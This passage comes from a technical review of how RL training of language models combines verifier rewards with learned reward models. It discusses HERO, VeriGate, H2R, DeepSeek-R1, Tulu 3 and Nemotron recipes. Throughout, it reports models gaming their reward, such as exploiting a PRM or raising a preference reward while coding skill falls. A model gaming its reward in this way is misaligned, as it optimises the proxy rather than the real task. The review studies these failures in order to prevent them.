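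| Hard to verify | 47.4 / 54.2 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Half of each | 56.1 / 58.9 | 55.1 / 54.0 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO scored highest in every row, but the verifier and the reward model seem to contribute differently depending on the problems. On hard-to-verify problems, training with the verifier alone left the model slightly below its starting score of 48.2 on the first set of benchmarks, and HERO beat the reward model alone by only 1.7 points, so most of HERO's lead over the verifier there probably came from the reward model. On easy-to-verify problems, HERO clearly beat both the verifier alone and the reward model alone. The gain was smaller for a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 40.1 with HERO, 37.6 with the verifier and 38.1 with the reward model.

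Further tests suggest that HERO gains most from ranking failed answers. When Tao and colleagues used dense scores only among failed answers and gave every passed answer the same reward, the model scored 61.4 on easy-to-verify benchmarks and 68.4 on hard-to-verify problems. It scored 59.4 and 62.2 in the comparison version, which apparently used dense scores only among passed answers.

In tests of different band widths, 0.05 worked best on easy-to-verify tasks, 0.1 or 0.2 helped on mixed tasks, and still wider bands made results slightly worse. With ordinary GRPO, these differences must come from groups with mixed results, since the width has no effect in tied groups.

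In an appendix, Tao and colleagues replaced the bands with a weighted combination. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the verifier, the model scored 57.6, 58.7 and 55.9 on the easy benchmarks, compared with 62.0 for HERO. On hard-to-verify problems, it scored between 60.2 and 61.4, compared with 73.2 for HERO.

Oddly, the mixture with the most weight on the verifier did worst, below even the verifier alone. The cause may be the scale of the learned scores. In a separate run with only the reward model, the average score climbed from below 5 to above 40 on some data. If the mixture used raw scores like these, a gap of more than 9 points between two answers' learned scores could outweigh correctness even with a weight of 0.9 on the verifier. The test is good evidence against adding scores without checking their scale, but it provides little evidence about sums whose learned part is small enough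 to keep correct answers ranked above incorrect ones.

### VeriGate: using the proxy only after total failure

Agrawal and colleagues keep the proxy out of every group in which the verifier gives any preference. Their method, VeriGate, works as follows:

1. Sample eight answers to a prompt and check each one.
2. If some pass and some fail, use ordinary GRPO and ignore the PRM.
3. If all pass, leave the prompt alone, because the model has already solved it.
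4. If all fail, have the PRM score every step. Credit each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps in that answer. Then subtract the mean of these sums over the whole group and divide by their standard deviation.

The sums in the last step reward an early move that leads to good later work, but they can also reward padding. Suppose one failed answer has three steps and another has six, and the PRM scores every step 0.8. The sums are 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8 for the short answer, and 4.8, 4.0, 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8 for the long one. After subtracting the mean of 2.4 and dividing by the standard deviation, the first step of the long answer gets an advantage of +1.84 and the first step of the short one gets zero, even though the PRM scored both steps the same. Cheng and colleagues had the same kind of problem when their training collapsed after they added up step scores in the ordinary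 way.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum in a group, or multiplying every sum by the same positive factor, doesn't change the advantages they compute. They argue that this blocks a common form of reward hacking, in which a stylistic habit raises every score. But a habit that adds 0.1 to every step's score doesn't shift the sums uniformly. In a six-step answer, it adds 0.6 to the sum that starts at the first step and only 0.1 to the sum that starts at the last. GRPO gives the same protection to any single score per answer, so the proof is not a reason to prefer VeriGate over other proxies normalized within a group.

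#### The effect of the gate

The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on MATH problems. The averages below cover six maths benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, verifier only | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, verifier only | 26.6% |
| Product of PRM scores, all groups | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM scores, with the gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, all groups | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

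Adding the gate raised the average by 16.7 points when the PRM gave each answer one score and by 6.1 points when it credited individual steps. With the gate, step credit added only 1.1 points, so restricting the PRM helped much more than making its feedback more detailed. But the ungated versions used no verifier, so they don't show how a weighted sum would have done. In a separate test without a gate, Agrawal and colleagues added the verified reward to every step's PRM score at several weights. Increasing the verifier's weight didn't consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

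The published gain of about 20% makes VeriGate's lead over GRPO look larger than it is. That figure averages relative gains, while overall accuracy rose by 3.0 points. More than two-thirds of that increase comes from one benchmark, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, came within 1.2 points of VeriGate overall and beat it by 2.8 points on MATH-500.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published gain of about 12% corresponds to 1.6 points. Accuracy did not change on one benchmark and rose by 0.3, 0.7 and 1.8 points on three others. It rose by 3.6 points on AMC and by 3.3 on AIME, where 3.3 points is one problem out of 30.

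#### Whether it helped with the failed prompts

Prompts that the model had never solved are a better test of VeriGate's purpose. Agrawal and colleagues collected 2,969 such MATH prompts after one pass of GRPO and trained fresh models on them alone. VeriGate averaged 24.7% on the six benchmarks and GRPO 14.9%, which suggests that the PRM helped. But GRPO had reached 24.8% when trained on the full prompt set, so training on the failed prompts with the PRM was no better than ordinary training.

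A second, independent PRM, Math-Shepherd, also scored the trained models' answers. The model trained directly on the first PRM's product score got 0.51 from that PRM and 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, a strong sign of proxy exploitation. VeriGate got 0.20 and 0.14. VeriGate's reasoning therefore scored higher on Math-Shepherd, but it did not produce more correct answers, with a verified reward of 0.016 compared with 0.017 for the directly trained model.

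This might still be progress, since reasoning can improve before final answers do. But two learned models may give high scores to the same features of wrong solutions. The evidence that VeriGate reduces exploitation is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps models solve problems they previously failed.

### Paying for quality only after success

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, give no credit at all for good reasoning in a wrong answer. They collected 151 maths problems, each with three linked questions, the last of which usually asks for a proof. During training, the model saw solutions to the first two questions as hints, but it had to answer the third without them in the test. A language model, o3-mini, compared each proof with a human-written solution, judged it correct or wrong and rated its reasoning p from 1 to 5. The reward was

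$$r = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4\min(1,\,p/4) & \text{if correct} \\ 0 & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

A correct proof with a rating of 1 receives a reward of 0.7, and one with a rating of 4 or 5 receives 1. The same judge decides both correctness and the rating, so correctness here isn't a verified outcome in the strict sense. Two of the researchers graded 20 randomly chosen proofs without knowing the judge's verdicts and agreed with it on 19.

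The trained model solved 45.65% of the test problems with this hard gate, 41.30% with a soft gate that allowed some reward for wrong answers, and 39.13% with a plain sum. The test had only 46 problems, so these percentages correspond to 21, 19 and 18 solved. Even when averaged over three training runs, differences of two or three problems are weak evidence. Single runs of the baseline without hints varied by more than that, solving 11, 15 and 16 problems.

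The choice of weights had just as large an effect. Tu and colleagues tried nine combinations of the base reward and the rating threshold, and accuracy ranged from 39.37% to 45.65%. The reported hard-gate result is the best of the nine, and the worst did about as well as using no gate. The data had no separate validation set, so Tu and colleagues probably chose the best combination on the test problems. The hints also seem to have mattered more than the ratings. Models trained with the same gated reward but with hints from unrelated problems did no better than ordinary GRPO.

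Tu and colleagues also report that the gate eliminated reward hacking. They define the hacking rate as the share of wrong answers rated 3 or higher, and give it as 34.2% without a gate, 18.7% with the soft gate and 0% with the hard gate. The zero can't describe the ratings that the judge actually gave. If every wrong answer had a whole-number rating below 3, and every correct answer had the maximum of 5, the average would be

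$$0.4565\times 5 + 0.5435\times 2 \approx 3.37$$

Tu and colleagues report an average of 3.89. The zero probably counts wrong answers that *earned reward* for a high rating, and the hard gate makes that count zero by definition. The zero doesn't show that the model stopped writing plausible but invalid proofs.

#### Other rewards with the same gate

Programming experiments provide better evidence that a learned score can help among correct answers. In *ReCode* (2025), Fan, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to compare pieces of reasoning, some of which a language model had deliberately improved or damaged. They added its score to the reward only when the program passed all its tests. If every program in a group passes, the tests cannot rank them, but the score can still favour sounder reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 58.5% on code benchmarks, compared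 with 54.9% after GRPO with outcome and format rewards.

The reward model chose the better reasoning in only 62.6% of 219 manually checked pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A mediocre proxy may therefore be good enough when it rewards only answers that have already passed the verifier.

*ETR* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same gate, but with the model's uncertainty about its next token in place of a learned reward. It measures this uncertainty after each reasoning step and rewards correct answers in which the uncertainty falls. As with potential-based shaping, a reward for the total fall would depend only on the uncertainty at the first and last steps, so *ETR* keeps a running trend that gives early falls more weight. In a 50-step answer, a fall at the second step counts nearly ten times as much as the same fall at the end.

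A wrong answer gets −1, and a correct one gets 1 plus a weighted bonus that is positive when uncertainty falls and negative when it rises. The bonus has no fixed lower limit, so a correct answer whose uncertainty rises enough could score below a wrong one. Restricting the bonus to correct answers therefore doesn't guarantee strict priority unless the bonus is also bounded.

On four benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 58.1% to 68.0% while its reasoning became 67% shorter. A version that rewarded only the total fall averaged 63.4% with much longer reasoning, so rewarding the trend probably helped. But Xiong and colleagues didn't compare the reward with an ungated version or with outcome-only GRPO, so training on correctness may account for a good part of the gain.

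### Should a proxy rank wrong answers?

Tao and colleagues found that scoring wrong answers was the most useful part of HERO, whereas Tu and colleagues found that giving wrong answers credit was harmful. Their experiments are more comparable than they look, because Tu and colleagues' plain sum may also have put every correct answer first. If it kept the same weights, a wrong answer could earn at most 0.4 and a correct one at least 0.7.

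Tu and colleagues also used groups of only two answers. When one is correct and the other wrong, GRPO gives them +1 and −1 with or without the gate. When both are correct, the reward is the same in both versions. Removing the gate therefore changes the update only when both answers are wrong. If the success rate is 30% on every problem, both answers are wrong in 0.7², or 49%, of pairs. So the comparison isolates the disputed use of the proxy fairly well, but the test was far too small to measure a difference of a few points.

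The effect may still be real in both experiments. There are several possible explanations.

#### Relative and absolute scores

HERO ranks each wrong answer against the others, while Tu and colleagues' sum adds a fixed amount for each rating. GRPO removes this difference in groups where every answer fails, so it doesn't make HERO safer there. In groups with mixed results, HERO's narrow bands limit the proxy's effect, but Tu and colleagues' pairs are too small for that to matter. The form of the score therefore can't explain why a proxy helped in all-wrong groups in one experiment and hurt in the other.

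#### Quality of the proxy

Tao and colleagues checked how well their reward model separated passing from failing answers in groups that contained both. In the median group, a passing answer had about a 92% chance of scoring above a failing one. In about 14% of groups, however, the scores were little better than chance.

When every answer in a group is wrong, the learned reward has to identify which one comes closest to a method that works. If it was trained only to separate correct answers from wrong ones, it must generalize to do this. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) relies on such generalization. It finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates correct from wrong answers, then uses that direction to rank answers in groups that are all wrong.

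A larger reward model isn't an obvious solution. When Tao and colleagues replaced their 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one, accuracy rose by 0.8 points on easy-to-verify problems but fell by 1.8 on hard-to-verify ones. Agrawal and colleagues found that their PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder collections. Learned rewards are thus least reliable on the problems where the verifier most often cannot separate answers.

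#### Wrong answers that were correct

Another explanation is that some of the "wrong" answers in HERO's groups were correct but unusually formatted. A reward model that ranks those answers highly corrects the verifier's mistake. Tao and colleagues present this as one of HERO's benefits. Such mistakes would also explain why ranking failed answers helped more on hard-to-verify problems than on easy ones.

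Correct answers marked as failures probably aren't the whole explanation, because the test of scores among failed answers used training problems that the checker could verify. The checker may still have rejected some correct answers, but fewer of them. Tu and colleagues' judge had a reference proof and could accept different wording, so the answers it marked wrong probably included fewer correct ones.

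#### Difficulty

A proxy that learns from a model's successes can't learn anything if the model never succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested this on a graph-search task. Two of its methods estimated the value of each step by having the model finish the answer several times from that point. When the untrained model never succeeded, every estimate was zero, and none of the methods solved the task. All of them solved an easier version on which the model started with a success rate of about 20%.

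A reward model trained on other problems can still score answers differently when all of them are wrong, but training a model toward the highest-scoring wrong answers may not lead it to a correct one. On somewhat easier problems, the reward model only needs to make an occasional success more likely, after which the verifier's rewards can guide training. HERO's easy-to-verify training problems were probably closer to this case than Tu and colleagues' proof problems, which their models rarely solved before training.

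Rewarding verified partial progress can help on hard problems without relying on a proxy to rank failures. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits hard maths problems into sub-questions whose answers a rule-based verifier can check. If fewer than four of eight attempts succeed, the model tries the problem again with the sub-questions in the prompt. It gets credit for a correct sub-answer only if all earlier ones are also correct. With three sub-questions, the reward is 0.33 for getting the first two right, 0.5 for all three, and 1 for all three plus the main problem.

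Rewarding checked progress on sub-questions raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 55.80% with outcome-only GRPO to 65.86%. A second stage, which used a language model's judgment of the reasoning only for correct answers, added 0.49 points and made responses 16% shorter. On another training collection, the two stages added 8.78 and 2.43 points. The sub-questions also guide the model's reasoning, so the first gain isn't due to the reward alone. Still, these results suggest rewarding checked progress before the model succeeds and using a learned score afterwards. This fits Tao and colleagues' finding that wrong answers contain useful information and Tu and colleagues' refusal to let a judge reward wrong answers.

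#### An experiment that would settle it

The deciding experiment would train copies of one model on the same problems with the same group size, varying only the reward for groups in which every answer fails. One copy would get no reward signal from those groups, another would get learned scores, and a third would get random scores. The random scores are a necessary control because Niu and colleagues obtained most of their gain from a ranking that was random within each class.

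Researchers would need to repeat this with proxies of different quality and at different levels of difficulty, such as starting success rates of 5% and 0.1%. They would also need answers that a checker can judge almost without error. They could then add false rejections. If HERO helps mainly by rewarding correct answers that the checker wrongly rejects, its advantage should shrink when the checker makes few errors. If proxy quality matters most, the advantage should grow with the proxy's ability to identify failed answers from which the model can recover. Researchers could measure that ability by restarting the model from partway through each failed answer. The main result should be the model's later success rate on prompts it had failed, since a higher proxy score would not show that the model had improved.

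### How much exploitation a gate prevents

VeriGate's gate penalizes a wrong answer, however high its PRM score, when another answer in the group is correct. The model can still exploit the PRM when every answer fails, because the PRM alone then determines what training encourages. On the collection where the smaller model failed every attempt at 82.9% of prompts, the PRM would supply the signal for more than four-fifths of the groups that contribute to training, so it would be the main source of training signal rather than an occasional fallback.

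How much the gate uses the proxy changes as the model learns. With eight attempts per group, raising the success rate from 5% to 20% cuts the share of groups with no correct answer from 66% to 17%. The gate therefore uses the proxy less automatically, whereas Zhao and colleagues had to choose when to reduce its weight. But if the model lowers its success rate from 10% to 5% by exploiting the proxy, the share rises from 43% to 66%, which gives the proxy more influence while it is doing harm.

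A model that learns to write long, orderly nonsense on hard problems may also start to do so on easier ones. The verifier discourages this habit only in groups where answers that have it fail more often than answers that don't. If every answer in a group has the habit, the verifier can't discourage it.

Applying the learned reward only to answers that pass the verifier avoids encouraging plausible failures. When every answer is correct, the learned reward can still determine which answers are reinforced, and it may favour a style that works less well on other problems, but each answer it reinforces has at least passed the check. This gating also leaves the hardest prompts without a signal. Verma warns that gating too strictly on a very hard task makes it difficult to get learning started, which was the original problem.

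For those prompts, penalizing detectable mistakes may be safer than rewarding apparent progress. *RLVP* argues this for agents that act in several steps, because a program can often recognize a bad move, while real partial success is rare on hard tasks. A designer who has only a learned score can limit how strongly it encourages wrong answers, as Niu and colleagues' clipping does. This reduces exploitation but gives up some possible learning. That trade-off seems reasonable, given how little VeriGate improved the verified reward on failed prompts, until there is evidence that the failures a learned score ranks higher lead to later successes.

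## How published training recipes combine the two signals

In most of the experiments above, a verifier and a learned model scored the same answer. Developers of large models rarely do this in their published recipes. They use a verifier for prompts with a checkable answer and a learned judge for the rest.

These recipes come from developers who release their models' weights, because closed developers disclose little about their rewards. They are weaker evidence than experiments because each recipe changes many things at once and developers tend to publish the ones that worked. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) notes that developers usually train on many datasets at once, which hides how much each one contributed. A recipe therefore shows that a way of combining rewards can work at scale, but it seldom shows that this way works better than an alternative.

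### DeepSeek-R1: a learned reward for the last 400 steps

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also published in *Nature*, describes two models from DeepSeek. The earlier one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained with GRPO on maths, coding and logic questions, using only computed rewards. An answer matcher or test cases determined the accuracy reward, and the model earned a format reward for putting its reasoning between the right tags. The model's accuracy on the AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

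DeepSeek did not use learned rewards for reasoning, either for whole answers or for individual steps, because it had seen models exploit such rewards in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of compute and complicated the process.

Even this reward didn't give correctness strict priority. The accuracy and format rewards had equal weights, so if each is worth 0 or 1, a wrong answer with the right tags scores the same as a correct answer without them. This probably mattered little, because tags are easy to learn. Once every answer in a group has them, the format reward no longer affects the update.

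R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward when training its main model, DeepSeek-R1, equal to the share of words in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward left maths scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek kept it because it made the output easier to read, but strict priority would not allow lower coding scores in exchange for readability.

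DeepSeek added learned rewards in the final stage of reinforcement learning. One reward model, trained on 66,000 pairs of responses to non-reasoning questions, scored helpfulness. Another, trained on 106,000 labelled responses, scored safety. Both applied to general prompts, while reasoning prompts kept their computed rewards. The stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. It had found that more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell.

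*DeepSeek-R1* defines the reward for this stage as the sum of a reasoning term, a general term and a language term. Each prompt is either a reasoning prompt or a general one, so an answer presumably gets only one of the first two terms rather than a weighted sum of both. The helpfulness model scores only the final summary of a response, to limit interference with the reasoning. This protection is partial, because under GRPO a high-scoring summary also reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

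The drop in Codeforces performance is the most informative result here. If that run used the helpfulness reward only on general prompts, as the final recipe does, then a learned reward can lower performance on verifiable tasks even when it doesn't score answers to them.

### Tulu 3: one direct comparison

*Tulu 3* reports one of the few direct tests of adding the two signals. It compares training on GSM8K with the verifier's reward alone and with a reward model's score added, each at six strengths of the KL penalty. The verifier's reward alone led to better GSM8K performance, and the sum gave noisier results, especially on the average over all benchmarks. The paper therefore recommends against using the reward model's scores. But the test covers only one fairly easy task and one reward model, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

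The reward model was still useful as a starting point for the value model in PPO, the older algorithm the team used for training. PPO's value model is a separate model that predicts how much reward an answer will earn, and these predictions serve as the baseline. Starting it from a general reward model gave the best results. The learned score then acts as a first guess that training on verified results can correct, much like the potential in neutral shaping.

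Training ran in the reverse order of DeepSeek's, with preference tuning first and the verifier last. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the verifier stage raised accuracy on GSM8K from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. Some runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K, but those models tended to do worse elsewhere, so maximizing a verified reward can also weaken other skills.

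### Recipes from 2026

More recent reports keep the division between kinds of prompt and differ mainly in how they put the results together.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rule-based checkers for logic, instruction following and code, and a model-based verifier for maths and science. Over 450 training steps on an internal model, the model-based verifier gave results 2.0% better on average than a standard rule-based maths checker. For unverifiable tasks, the recipe uses a generative reward model, a language model that reasons before it gives a score. This model compares each response with a fixed reference response and estimates how likely the new one is to be better.

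*Nemotron 3 Super* (NVIDIA, 2026) trains on all its verifiable tasks together, then on software engineering, and finally on human preferences. Software engineering has its own stage because its attempts are slow to generate and would slow down training on the other tasks.

*GLM-5* (2026) starts with binary outcome rewards in four domains, including maths, science and reasoning with tools. A later stage for general tasks combines rules with two kinds of learned reward. The team finds that ordinary outcome-level reward models give steadier scores than generative reward models but are easier to exploit. Training on one objective after another can erode earlier skills, so the team ends with distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the final checkpoints of the earlier stages.

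*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) relies much more on distillation. DeepSeek trains more than ten specialists, each with its own prompts and rewards. Rules and test cases score the tasks that are easy to verify. For the others, the model being trained also acts as a generative reward model, scoring answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust but reports no comparison with a separate judge. Distillation then merges the specialists into one model, entirely replacing the previous version's mixed reinforcement learning stage.

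NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines several of these structures. A joint stage sends each answer to the verifier or reward model for its task type. NVIDIA then trains specialist teachers from the resulting model and distils them into one student.

| Recipe | Prompts with a check | Prompts with a learned score | How the parts come together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Maths, code, logic | Helpfulness, safety | Learned rewards only in the last 400 steps |
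| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Logic, instructions, code, maths and science | Open-ended tasks, research reports | Separate reward systems |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | All verifiable tasks | Human preferences | Learned reward in the last stage |
| *GLM-5* | Reasoning tasks | General tasks, blended with rules | Successive stages, then distillation |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Easily verified tasks | Tasks scored by written criteria | Specialists, then distillation |
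| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Maths, science, code, agent tasks, vision | Chat and human preferences | Joint stage, specialists, then distillation |

These recipes often use a language model to check answers. For the reasoning specialist in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 90% of the prompts are science, 5% maths and 5% competitive programming. Tests score the programs, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash judges the maths and science answers, so the correctness signal comes from a learned model on 95% of the prompts. Verifying an answer is a much narrower task than judging quality, and such a judge is probably harder to fool than a reward model, but it can still make systematic mistakes.

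#### When two rewards do reach the same answer

*GLM-5* calls correctness a prerequisite for everything else in its general stage, on the grounds that a polished response with factual errors can mislead people. This sounds like strict priority, but its description of the blended reward includes no formula or weights, so it isn't clear whether a polished wrong answer can outscore a plain correct one.

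Research methods are more explicit about how they combine the two signals. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites the Qwen2.5-Math sum as an example. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) rewards good reasoning only when the answer is correct.

The video specialist in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* is trained with a rule of this kind, but with length in place of a learned score. A correct response keeps its full reward if its reasoning takes up to 1,024 tokens. Beyond that, a multiplier falls steadily to 0.95 at 4,096 tokens and stays there. The reward therefore favors short reasoning by at most 5%, as NVIDIA says, but ordinary GRPO can magnify that preference when all 16 responses to a prompt are correct.

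The same specialist's training gives format strict priority over the verified outcome. A response with malformed reasoning tags gets an advantage of −5, even if its answer is right. With 16 responses per prompt, the lowest advantage GRPO can give a wrong answer is −√15, or about −3.9. The update therefore penalizes a correct answer with malformed tags more than any wrong answer with well-formed ones.

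### Omni-Thinker: what training on one task does to the others

In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much different kinds of prompt interfere with each other. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on four kinds of task. Maths answers had to pass a symbolic check, code had to pass every test, and answers to general questions had to match a reference. For creative writing, GPT-4.1-mini compared each response with a reference response and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. All four tasks also rewarded correct formatting.

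The table gives test accuracy in percent for the three checked tasks and, for writing, the win rate against GPT-4 on MT-Bench, a benchmark that also uses a language model as judge.

| Training | Maths | General questions | Code | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 41.5 | 29.6 | 74.2 |
| Maths only | 56.9 | 37.9 | 29.9 | 74.2 |
| General questions only | 55.1 | 51.3 | 30.5 | 63.0 |
| Code only | 55.1 | 40.1 | 36.1 | 71.6 |
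| Writing only | 56.0 | 42.0 | 30.1 | 78.3 |
| All four mixed | 54.8 | 48.8 | 32.1 | 83.0 |
| One after another, writing last | 60.4 | 52.2 | 35.4 | 84.2 |

Training on writing alone, the only task with a learned reward, did not lower scores on the checked tasks. The largest drop was in the writing score, which fell by 11 points after training on general questions, a checked task. Training on one checked task could also lower the score on another, as maths training did for general questions.

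Mixing all four kinds of prompt in every batch gave scores 2 to 4 points lower on each checked task than training on that task alone. *Olmo 3* (2025) similarly found that a run mixing maths, code, instruction following and chat improved every domain, but each by less than a run on that domain alone.

Li, Zhou and colleagues got better results by training on one task at a time in a chosen order. They measured the effect of training on task i on the accuracy of task j as

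$$\mathrm{BWT}_{ij} = \log \mathrm{Acc}_j(\text{after training on } i) - \log \mathrm{Acc}_j(\text{before})$$

For general questions and writing, this is log(63.0/74.2), or about −0.16. Tasks are ordered by how much performance they lose from training on the others, with the largest losses last so that no later training can overwrite those tasks. The resulting order was code, maths, general questions, writing. It beat mixed training on all four tasks, by 3.4 points on average. More than half of the lead in maths comes from one small benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 70.0% against 51.0%.

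The order mattered a great deal. In two runs that put general questions first, accuracy on those questions ended at 39.0% and 36.3%, both below the untrained model's accuracy.

Li, Zhou and colleagues trace part of the interference to how random the model's word choices are. Maths and code training made outputs less random on every task, and writing training made them more random. They also trained a model on general questions at a higher sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, and its accuracy was 13.9%, compared with 51.4% at the normal temperature. This shows how a learned reward could affect checked tasks unrelated to writing, but they set the temperature by hand, so it doesn't show that writing training does as much damage.

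These results favour bringing in the learned reward last, as DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron 3 Super do. However, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) found that training on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than NVIDIA's earlier staged training. The two findings may be compatible, since much depends on which tasks share a stage and the order of the stages. None of the recipes compares dividing the signals with using a well-scaled sum or a gate on the same prompts.

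### The data mixture as a set of weights

On a prompt with a verifier, division by prompt type gives the verifier sole authority. This goes further than strict priority, because no learned score even breaks ties. The model's parameters, however, serve every kind of prompt. If a share p of the prompts has a verifier, joint training maximizes

$$J(\theta) = p\,V(\theta) + (1-p)\,Q(\theta)$$

where V is the average verified reward on those prompts and Q the average learned score on the others. This is a weighted sum over policies. With p = 0.8, a change that costs one point of V is worth making if it adds more than four points to Q. So division settles the priority for single answers and leaves the choice between policies to whoever sets the data mixture.

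The prompt mixture is a poor guide to how much each reward influences training, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group and learns nothing from groups whose responses all receive the same reward. Suppose 80 of 100 prompts have a verifier and the other 20 have a learned score. If half of the verified groups tie and none of the learned-score groups do, 40 verified groups and 20 learned-score groups contribute to the update, a ratio of 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. As the model masters the verified prompts, more of those groups tie and the learned reward gains influence, unless developers replace the easy prompts. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), whose joint stage includes maths, code, chat and safety, describes profiling the rewards before training. This helps at the start, but the number of tied groups changes as the model learns.

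Mixtures can also help, because training on one kind of prompt can improve performance on another. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* reports that a Nemotron 3.5 Super model trained only on single requests with complex constraints gained 8.3 points on a benchmark of longer conversations. In such cases, there is no conflict for a priority rule to resolve.

Training separate specialists keeps the rewards apart for longer, but the conflict returns when developers merge them. *DeepSeek-V4* minimizes

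$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

Each term measures how far the student's word probabilities are from those of specialist i, and the weight $w_i$ usually depends on how important that specialist is. The formula includes no verifier, so correctness affects the student only through what the specialists learned from their own rewards. When the student can't match all the specialists, the weights determine which ones it matches most closely.

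*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports the weight of each teacher model as a share of prompts. In the first round of distillation, 35% of prompts go to the specialist for agent tasks, 25% to the reasoning specialist, 20% to the specialist trained mainly on human preferences and 15% to the specialist for visual tools. The other 5% go to a frozen copy of the student's starting point, which discourages drift. The second, larger round gives the preference specialist 30% and drops the agent and reasoning specialists, whose prompts go to the frozen copy.

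Over both rounds, the preference specialist guides about 27% of the prompts, while the agent and reasoning specialists together guide about 16%. Some benchmarks peaked within a few steps and then declined, so NVIDIA put the skills that improve fastest in the first round and the slower ones in the second. The shares therefore don't mean that NVIDIA values chat above reasoning. But even shares chosen to suit the speed of learning act as weights, and they can reduce accuracy on checked tasks. A developer who wanted the verified outcome to come first would have to compare the finished models from several mixtures, keep those with the highest verified accuracy, and use the learned score only to choose among them.
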